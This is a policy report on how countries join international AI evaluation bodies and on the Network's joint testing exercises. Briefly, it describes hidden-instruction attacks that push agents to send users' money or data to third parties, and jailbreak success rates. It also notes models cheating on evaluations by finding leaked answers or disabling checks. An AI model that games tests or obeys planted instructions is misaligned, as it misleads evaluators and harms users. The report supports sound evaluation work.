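# What a country needs before it can take part in international AI evaluation and audit bodies

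## The international bodies and how countries join them

Several governments run public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have coordinated this work through a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new treaty organisation based in Shanghai, deal with AI more broadly. A government that wants to take part in international AI testing needs to know which of these bodies do any testing, how to join them, and what it can do once it has joined.

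### Evaluation, audit and the reasons for joint work

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Its testers first write down the question the test should answer and who will act on the result. They choose or build a set of tasks, such as finding a known flaw in a piece of software, and decide how to score them. Then they try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, by rewording the instructions, changing the settings, and giving the model tools that a real attacker would have. After running the test, they read the transcripts, because a low score can mean either that the model lacked the skill or that the test environment crashed. They report the result with a margin of uncertainty and enough detail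 for someone else to repeat the test.

The Network's members agree on most of this. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) summary of their December 2025 talks, includes clear objectives, repeatable methods, quality checks and uncertainty estimates among the points of consensus. The open questions are fairly basic. Members had not settled whether an evaluation needs a "risk model" (a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm in the real world), how much evaluators should publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, or how to test a whole AI system (a model plus the software and tools around it) as opposed to the model alone. Because the methods are still changing, a country that joins now will find the work harder to learn but will have more chance to influence it.

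An audit is a check by an outside party of whether a developer's claims, safeguards or procedures meet a stated standard. If a company has promised to keep its most capable model away from unvetted customers, an auditor asks for the access records, talks to the staff who approve accounts, and compares the findings with the promise. An evaluation can simply report a measurement, but an audit must judge whether the company meets the standard. Because an audit requires an outside party, a developer can evaluate its own model but cannot audit itself. In practice the two overlap, since an auditor may well order an evaluation to find out whether a safeguard works. They require different things of a government because testers need access to the model, while auditors also need access to the company's files, usually under a law or contract.

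One reason governments evaluate AI models jointly is that people use the same models in many countries and languages. The Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently from one language or culture to another. A British team can check a model's refusals in English far more easily than in Swahili or Korean.

Comparability is probably the stronger reason. Two institutes can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores because one allowed longer answers or gave credit for partial solutions. Unless they agree on such choices beforehand, neither can rely on the other's result, and each has to spend limited money, staff and time repeating the work.

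The British government gives a more political reason. In a press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it argues that public trust is vital to AI adoption and presents the Network as a way to build it. This may be right, but the press release offers no evidence, and the technical reasons would be enough without it.

### The Network from 2024 to 2026

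The Network grew out of a declaration at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 governments there released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Exactly six months later, on 21 November 2024, representatives of the ten founding members met in San Francisco and launched what they then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued that day, they affirmed the Seoul text and chose four areas of common work:

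- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems;
- testing, which may include joint testing exercises, in which several members run agreed tests on the same models;
- guidance, for example on how to interpret test results;
- inclusion of countries and other partners outside the group.

Auditing is not on the list.

The ten members are the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Canada, Australia and Kenya. The European Commission signed for the EU. France is the only EU state that is also a member in its own right.

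Most members take part through an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The official names vary and have moved away from the word "safety". The British institute replaced it with "security". France calls its body the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 but is still the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). An office's work is therefore a better guide than its name to whether it belongs in this group.

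The Network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The new name replaced "safety institutes" with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, a new role for the country. The UK government described the change as a re-focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

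The group's purpose seems to have changed along with its name. In 2024 the founders wrote about risks, mitigations and minimising harm. By the end of 2025 the stated purpose was to build shared scientific understanding of how to measure what advanced AI can do. Governments wary of the politics of AI safety probably have less reason to object to joining now, but the group probably also has less use for members that cannot do such measurements.

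Members planned to meet next at the India AI Impact Summit, in a country that is not itself a member, and then gathered in Seoul in July 2026 on the margins of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Companies and civil society groups attended too. The occasion coincided with the completion of the Network's first best-practice document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The document is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that built the model. It covers:

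- how to define the purpose of a test and pick suitable benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which testers compare models;
- how to keep results comparable, from the settings under which a model produces its answers to the criteria for scoring them;
- how to improve elicitation step by step;
- how to keep logs and track down faults.

It complements an existing American guide, NIST AI 800-2, and does not replace it.

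Three members also published papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments. The Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible about aims and methods, except for details that would help someone misuse a model, such as datasets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber hazards.

A small country might read the French contribution first, because it deals with evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. INESIA recommends that they first ask what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step, then run light tests and go deeper only where these show a signal. A modest institute could work this way, although it would still need someone who can tell a signal from noise.

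The membership lists from November 2024, December 2025 and July 2026 contain the same ten members, and there has been no sign of an eleventh since.

### What the mission statement requires of a member

Every current member is a founder. No country has publicly applied and been accepted or rejected, so there is no admission practice to study. That leaves the founding text as the only guide to how a country can join.

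The founders describe themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". This appears to be a low bar. A country could qualify with a government-mandated office inside a ministry or standards agency instead of a dedicated institute, and "facilitate" is a weaker verb than "conduct". The founders also call their institutes and offices "technical organisations", so a purely diplomatic office would fit the description badly. But they mention no minimum staff or budget, no computing power, no legal powers over companies and no access to unreleased models. Nor do they mention a domestic research programme, meaning sustained public funding inside the country for developing new evaluation methods.

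It is hard to read the founding text as obliging even the members who signed it to do research, let alone as requiring research of countries that join later. It describes what the founders intended to do as a group, "in line with our mandates", and qualifies each of the four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member whose mandate covers testing or guidance but no original research is consistent with that wording. Research is first on the list, and a country without researchers would probably have little to say in the group, but this concerns how useful a member would be rather than whether it can join.

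The passage on inclusion can mislead in the other direction, because it offers outsiders help without promising them membership. The founders say they plan to engage countries "at all levels of development" and share information and technical tools with them, so that more people can take part in the science of AI safety.

The mission statement sets no criteria for new members and no procedure for applying or leaving. It does not specify who decides on admission or by what majority, and it creates no observer status. The public accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings do not provide this information either, though the members may have agreed on a procedure elsewhere. Presumably, an interested government would begin by asking the United Kingdom, as coordinator, and would need the goodwill of all ten members.

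A published entry rule for the Network would not be hard to write. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI, runs a consortium on AI measurement that has brought together more than 280 organisations, including companies, nonprofits and state and local governments. Participation is open to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, MeriTalk reports. Applicants can send a letter of interest at any time, and NIST expects to review the letters about twice a year. The consortium is an example of a published entry test based on contribution, though it is a national body for organisations and so sets no precedent for admitting states. The Network's founding text contains no such test for an outside government to prepare for.

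### The UN Panel and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are individual experts, not states. The General Assembly decided to create such a panel in September 2024, in the Pact for the Future, and set its terms of reference on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, titled in the official Russian version *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The same resolution covers the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

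A government therefore cannot join the Panel. One of its nationals can have a seat, but the seat belongs to the expert. A country with one outstanding scientist and no testing body could in principle see that scientist appointed, while a country with a large institute could have no one on the Panel. The Panel assesses the scientific evidence about AI and does not test models, so a seat gives a country no practice in evaluation, though it may add to the standing of the country's scientists.

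States join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty. China proposed the organisation in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, which made their countries founding members. It lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and reports that ten signatories are African and twelve are Asian.

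Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined the founding signatories later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had put the number of founding members at 38 and invited more countries to join, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a Chinese business news report. None of the signatories named in these reports belongs to the Network, but the reports don't name several of the African and Asian signatories.

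To join, a government signs the agreement and then approves it under its own law. China was the first to ratify, through the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress, in November 2026. Russia accepted the agreement by government decree. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026 as the date of both the decree and the agreement's entry into force. That date may therefore apply only to Russia, and it is not clear that the agreement is yet in force for everyone.

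The agreement seems to require very little technical capacity from new members. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, reports WAICO's claim that any state can join. WAICO's Council may also grant observer status to any non-member state that asks for it, and to intergovernmental organisations. A country with no AI institute, evaluators or AI industry could apparently become a full member if its government wants to and its domestic procedure allows it.

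The Russian, Kazakhstani and Chinese accounts of what members would take part in do not mention model testing. When Russia signed, its government listed closer alignment of technical standards, interoperability (making systems from different suppliers work together) and support for open-source development among the main functions, as RIA Novosti's *Россия вошла в число стран-учредителей Всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026) reports. Kazakhstan's summary of the draft agreement, in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, describes common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only. The Chinese spokesman emphasized practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the Global South.

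That could change, because the Russian list is explicitly partial and the agreement allows for additions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that the agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. But the Council, which takes the decisions, may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups as it sees fit, and one of these could later deal with evaluation.

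Magliveras also thinks that WAICO could influence the UN's work. If WAICO produced binding principles on AI, he argues, the UN could hardly leave it out of the deliberations before the Global Dialogue, and a UN panel drafting a legal instrument would have to take its work into account. Both conditions would be hard to meet, and WAICO is still being set up. Still, a country that cares which standards others will one day use to audit AI systems has some reason to follow WAICO's work in Shanghai, even if it wants to do its testing elsewhere.

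### Admission and contribution as separate questions

Of these bodies, only the Network tests models, and its conditions of entry are the hardest to find out. In November 2024, its founding text called for a mandate and a technical office. The British, Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes all showed or published technical work around the Seoul meeting. That work is evidence of what an active member contributes, but it doesn't establish what any of the ten members had to show in November 2024, or that a government needs a similar institute before it can apply.

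To be admitted, a country needs the consent of existing members, a government decision to give an office the job and, in WAICO's case, a signature and an act of approval. To contribute, it also needs people who can design and run a test, access to models worth testing, and partners who will trust it with sensitive results.

A government might take a seat but have nobody to send to the technical sessions. Or it might build a competent team and stay outside for years. That team could still follow the Network's published guidance, test open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) and publish its findings. Before it spends money, a government should decide whether it lacks a seat or a team, because getting one will not by itself provide the other.

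## Levels of participation, from membership to testing

A government that joins the Network must still decide what to do there. It may attend meetings and help make decisions, receive other members' results, supply test material, run agreed tests on models that anyone can obtain, test models before their release, or check another member's findings. The Network has set no minimum requirements, so the minimums in the table are inferences from what each kind of work involves and from what members did in three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025.

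| Activity | What it involves | The least it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attending and voting | Sending a delegate to meetings and taking part in decisions | A place in the body, and someone who can follow a technical discussion |
| Receiving results | Reading and using what other members have found | Someone who can judge a test report; for confidential results, also secure storage and the sender's trust |
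| Supplying test material | Writing or translating tasks, for example in a national language, and grading the answers | People who know the language or subject, and an agreed format |
| Running agreed tests on public models | Putting the same tasks to the same model under the same settings as partners | Engineers, testing software, and either computing power or paid access to a hosted model |
| Testing unreleased models | Examining a model before customers can use it | All that testing a public model requires, plus the developer's consent or a legal power, and security the developer accepts |
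| Checking another member's findings | Regrading the answers or repeating the test | The other member's logs or code, and staff who can find mistakes in them |

A country does not have to take up these activities in order. It can write test questions without running a model, and it can sometimes attend meetings without being a member. Scientists from governments outside the Network were invited to the founding meeting in San Francisco, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). Anyone can read the published reports of the joint exercises. Voting is the least clear activity because the members have not published a voting rule.

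### The first exercise: three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their technical staff met weekly, and the other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave input and discussed the early findings. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents the exercise as a trial of the process, which is why the testers could use benchmarks on which models probably already scored close to the maximum.

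One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all showed Llama eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

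On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompts. It got an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the United Kingdom. All three scores are correct, but they measure performance at different levels of user effort.

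Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had given it worked examples only in English. The only Swahili result was therefore American, although Kenya was about to become a founding member. In the discussion afterwards, members recognised that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

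### The second exercise: ten languages

By February 2025, the members had tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore and Japan led this work. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a full set of 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards). Members translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

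Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages. A separate language model graded every answer as acceptable or not. Speakers of those languages at the members' institutes then graded the answers again, and their grade counted where the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15 points of the English result. The gaps were larger for jailbreaking. When Japan's team ran hidden-instruction attacks, 63.7% succeeded against one model in Japanese and 26.3% in English. English did worse on privacy, scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

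The judge model disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with a high of 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In Swahili, it failed to recognise a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...") as a refusal.

The reported figures come from a single run per language, and in most languages few people did the grading. Vij and colleagues also found literal translation inadequate, because an English name in a Telugu sentence changes what the test measures. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of model developers, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) when discussing how safety training can weaken outside English.

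A second strand dealt with hacking. The United Kingdom tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and on a benchmark that France had built for its own use, running more than 130,000 prompts in total. Japan and South Korea translated material so that members could compare languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for this strand, but it reports that members spent less time reconciling results than in November because they had agreed on their prompts beforehand.

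### The third exercise: AI agents

In July 2025 the Network published results on agents, which are AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

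One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two unnamed agents, a larger closed-weight model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Each was given 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent user asked the agent to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a third party. In a third kind, the request was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. To pass a task, an agent had to refuse the malicious request, resist the hidden instruction or, in the third kind, either finish the job safely or ask for clarification.

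Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not use its tools on a harmless task, which happened in about 30% of such tasks in English. Incompetence could also raise a score. Model B scored 8 points higher on leaks in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian graders suspect that it was just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

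The two judge models did worse than the single judge in February. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. They were usually too lenient.

Tests of agents were also harder to prepare. The testers had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks, and if a name changed in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could break. Graders sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Each result again came from one run, and a difference of 2 percentage points was about three tasks.

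The other strand was cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025); the others were UK AISI and Australia. They gave two open-weight models the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes, and going from five attempts to ten barely reduced the uncertainty.

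On Intercode, faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the scores may be too low.

The published report also shows why members should check one another's work. In its statistical analysis, Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature (a setting that makes output more random) and Model F did not, but the closing list of findings reverses the two models.

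Singapore and South Korea have since followed up on one question from the exercise by jointly evaluating how agents leak data in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026).

### What each member contributed

The table gives the main recorded tasks. "Graded" means that a member's own staff judged the models' answers.

| Member | First exercise, 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
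|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran tests | Ran all ten languages | Ran the fraud and leakage tests; graded Hindi |
| United Kingdom | Ran tests | Ran the cybersecurity tests | Led and helped run the cybersecurity tests |
| United States | Ran tests, including all the language tests | Input and analysis on cybersecurity | Not a listed participant, though testers used its version of Cybench |
| Japan | Input and discussion | Supplied translations; ran and graded Japanese | Graded Japanese; checked Singapore's English grades |
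| South Korea | Input and discussion | Translated cybersecurity tasks; graded Korean | Graded Korean; checked English grades; tested other settings and model sizes |
| Australia | Input and discussion | Repeated the Mandarin tests | Helped run the cybersecurity tests; graded Mandarin; checked English grades |
| France | Input and discussion | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark | Supplied a public set of tasks; graded French; tried another judge prompt |
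| Canada | Input and discussion | Graded Cantonese | Graded Farsi; helped analyse cybersecurity results |
| European Union | Input and discussion | Listed participant | Helped run the cybersecurity tests |
| Kenya | Input and discussion | Graded Swahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; graded Swahili; helped analyse cybersecurity results |

Kenya's part grew the most. Its staff wrote ten fraud tasks from scratch, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them. All the other tasks in the fraud and leakage strand came from public datasets, usually with changes.

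The grading may have mattered more. In the third exercise, the two judge models disagreed with Kenya's graders on 37.7% and 41.6% of Swahili tasks. If the graders were right, a foreign institute relying on either judge would have got more than a third of its Swahili verdicts wrong. In February, Swahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. The models and tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but native graders probably become more valuable as the tests get harder.

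In Swahili, Kenya's graders passed Model A on all 13 fraud tasks with a hidden instruction. On the same kind of task, the pass rate was 31% (four of 13) in English and 23% in Japanese. Model A may be safer in Swahili, or the Kenyan graders may have understood the rule differently. Kenya's analysis doesn't explain the gap, and it would take another Swahili speaker to settle it.

Someone else could have done most of this work. Canada graded Farsi and Cantonese, Singapore graded Hindi, and Australia graded Mandarin, none of which is an official language of the country that graded it. The American or British institute could have hired Swahili speakers or paid a university in Tanzania. Seah and colleagues describe nothing in the ten fraud tasks that only a Kenyan could have written.

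Speaking a language is not always enough to judge a model's answers in it. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about T.S. Eliot's poetry stopped working as a copyright test because his copyright had expired in Canada. Kenya's graders found that Model A shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking, and called for models to follow regional expectations about privacy. A fluent outsider would notice the missing check but might not know how much privacy a Kenyan patient expects from a clinic. Kenya's contribution was therefore useful and took fairly few resources, though another institute could have replaced most of it with some effort.

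A government can take on more demanding work by drawing on researchers from outside the ministry, as Australia did. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records that the department used staff from Data61, a unit of the national science agency CSIRO, for the second exercise. Five months later, Australia was one of the three members running the cybersecurity tests.

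### A proposal for three tiers of membership

The members divided up this work without formal ranks. Before the founding meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, had proposed three:

- Core members would be countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. In return they would help to run it and keep strong cybersecurity.
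- Associate members would be countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning. They would join working groups, receive some of the shared material and follow decisions without a vote.
- Observers could be other countries, international organisations, universities or companies. They would advise on particular projects and have no formal part in decisions.

Tiers let a country join early without giving it full access at once. If every member must take part in everything, the group may end up doing only what its weakest member can do. Some results also bear on national security, such as how well a model helps with cyberattacks. Companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if the findings will be shared with nine other governments. With tiers, a newcomer could work on languages or grading while only members able to protect sensitive files held them.

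Even a country in the top tier would still have to negotiate its own access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues advise against sharing such access through the Network at all, although doing so would let more institutes test the models and spare companies from dealing with each institute separately. They consider the information too sensitive, possibly even for some core members, and expect companies to prefer direct arrangements with individual governments.

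The main objection is that associates could become a permanent second class. They would have no vote on the rules for promotion and might be denied some of the material they need to improve. Joining the top tier requires an established institute, which costs money. Adan and colleagues set out no procedure or timetable for moving up, and they suggest permanent seats in a small secretariat for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United States and the United Kingdom. The associate tier would also combine countries that lack experience with countries, such as China, that core members may not trust, and hiring more engineers would help only the first group.

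The proposal partly addresses this. Working groups could admit countries that want to learn, joint funding could pay for members that cannot afford to take part, and the secretariat could rotate more seats as other institutes develop. But the funding would be voluntary at first, so a poor country could not count on it.

An informal ranking of members already exists. In the first exercise, three members ran the tests and seven commented, though no rule assigned these roles. With written criteria, those seven would at least know what to work towards, provided someone reviewed their status at fixed dates.

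Still, fixed ranks don't fit well with how countries have taken part in the exercises. The United States helped lead the first exercise but was not a listed participant in the third, and Kenya moved from commenting to writing tasks in eight months. Adan and colleagues also propose temporary project groups whose members are chosen for their expertise, and it seems better to apply the restrictions to these groups. The Network could limit who sees the files of one cybersecurity project without assigning each country a rank. A country left out because it lacked secure storage could join the next project once it had some.

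## Staff, tools and computing for evaluation

To run its own tests, a government needs people who can design them, software to carry them out and enough computing power to run the models. The Network's members have published two accounts of good practice. A newcomer can treat them as a standard of competence, though neither is a condition of entry.

### The Network's published standard

According to AISI's February 2026 summary, Network members agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including whatever they did to improve the model's performance, and should write their main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. Members expect quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even from evaluators with few resources. A small institute that skips these checks to save money therefore can't claim to follow the Network's practice.

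NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the network members' consensus as preliminary and links it to CAISI's draft guide to benchmark tests. A team that trains on this American guide will probably learn much of what the other members expect.

The more detailed account is NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance that members completed in July. (NAAIMES is short for the Network's current name.) It covers automated evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that in these evaluations no person directly judges each answer and a language model often does the scoring. NAAIMES's guidance is for evaluators who use existing tests. It doesn't cover how to build new tests, interpret results, attack a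 model's safeguards or measure whether a model helps people do harm. For tests of AI agents, it mostly refers readers to other guides.

NAAIMES expects automated evaluations to be among the first that new evaluators run, so the guidance is best read as describing what a beginner should be able to do. The agent tests in the third joint exercise required more skill, and members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to AISI.

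### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a country's computer emergency team asks a new institute whether an open-weight model can provide enough information about software flaws to help an inexperienced attacker. The institute finds a public benchmark of 500 short questions on software flaws.

Before running anything, the emergency team has to write down what the test will measure. The benchmark measures knowledge of software flaws, which is related to the ability to break into a computer but different from it. Someone who understands how real attacks happen has to argue that this knowledge is relevant to that ability. The team also has to say which result would change its advice, since otherwise there is little reason to run the test. This step needs expertise in the risk but no equipment.

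The institute then checks the benchmark's questions. If strong models already score close to 100%, the benchmark can't distinguish between them. If the questions have been online for years, the model's training data may include the answers. Keeping questions private reduces this risk, but someone has to write them. NAAIMES recommends reading the questions by hand where possible, which takes a subject specialist's time.

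Building a new set of tasks costs far more. UK AISI has a suite of cybersecurity tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so UK AISI is now building harder ones. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A small institute that pays for its own benchmark may have to replace it within a year or two.

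The next step is to write the protocol, which fixes the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring rules. This step also includes elicitation, which requires a researcher with practical experience of language models. NAAIMES warns against improving the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because the prompts may then work only for those questions. It suggests splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result.

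Splitting the questions makes the result less precise. Of the 500 questions, the institute might use 5 to explore, 370 to tune and 125 for the result. If the model gets 60% of the 125 right, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 if all 500 were used for the result. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that what usually matters is the absolute number of questions used for tuning. An institute that tuned on 100 questions and reported on 395 would have a margin of about 5 points. The team needs someone who can make this calculation before the test starts.

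To run the questions, the institute needs its own graphics processors or paid access to a hosted copy of the model. Hosted copies of the same model can differ. Some providers use quantisation, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory and can weaken its answers. NAAIMES advises evaluators to run the exploratory questions first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. An engineer should also start with small trial runs, keep full logs, and record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version.

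Models give different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero, so NAAIMES recommends asking each question several times. Repeats show how much the answers vary, but they do not make up for having too few questions.

A short program can score multiple-choice questions. For open answers, the institute will probably use a judge model with a written marking scheme, and people who know the subject must grade a representative sample to check the model's scores. The joint exercises showed that these people also need to know the language of the answers.

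The team also has to decide how to combine the results of repeated attempts. If a model solves a hard problem on 30% of attempts, its average score on that problem is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97%. The higher figure is relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one for a hospital that needs the right answer the first time.

Reading transcripts can show that a score is too low or too high. A model may fail because it refused to answer, misread the instructions or put the right answer in the wrong format. It may also succeed by cheating. NAAIMES's examples include searching for the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment and disabling a check the model would have failed. Another language model can search thousands of transcripts for such behaviour, but people have to check a sample of its findings, and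 they need enough technical knowledge to tell a clever solution from a cheat.

The report should contain the score, its margin of error and the limits of the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. In this example, the institute could tell the emergency team that the model answers about 60% of such questions correctly, give or take 9 points, but this score would not show that the model would succeed in an attack.

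### What free software saves

A newcomer can use free testing software instead of writing its own. UK AISI publishes a framework called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes one called Moonshot. These programs send questions to the model, handle errors, record the answers and include many public benchmarks. NAAIMES recommends such frameworks because they reduce programming mistakes and make it easier for other institutes to repeat a test.

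This probably saves a team with one or two engineers months of work, and it should also make joint testing easier. In the first joint exercise, the mathematics scores did not match because the teams used different answer-extraction rules and different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A shared extraction rule would have removed the first cause but not the second, because each team still chooses its own settings.

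An institute that uses Inspect still has to do the most expensive parts of an evaluation. It has to decide which risk matters to the country, pay for the computing and obtain the model. It also has to check the installed benchmarks, which may be too easy or already in the model's training data. If a judge model misgrades refusals in Swahili, Inspect will record those grades unchanged, and a Swahili speaker has to find the mistakes.

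UK AISI also shares some of its methods for free. Its *Science of Evaluations* lists work from 2025 on analysing transcripts, running elicitation experiments and checking judge models. The institute also presented an Engineering Playbook in Seoul. A new team can learn from these, but it needs staff who can follow statistical papers.

### Computing power and containment

Computing is unlikely to be the main expense when testing models on short questions. It may be when testing agents, because they can work on one task for hours and the result depends on when the tester stops them. UK AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of short cyber tasks, to keep results comparable over time, and allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks. It considers the lower limit too tight to show what the latest models can do.

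UK AISI and the security company Irregular both found that models solved substantially more cyber tasks with larger token budgets, and that newer models gained more than older ones. The third joint exercise found almost no gain from doubling the token limit, but it tested two open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and doubling is small compared with the forty-fold range of budgets that UK AISI now uses. A limit that barely affected those models' results may well cause evaluators to miss much of what a 2026 model can do.

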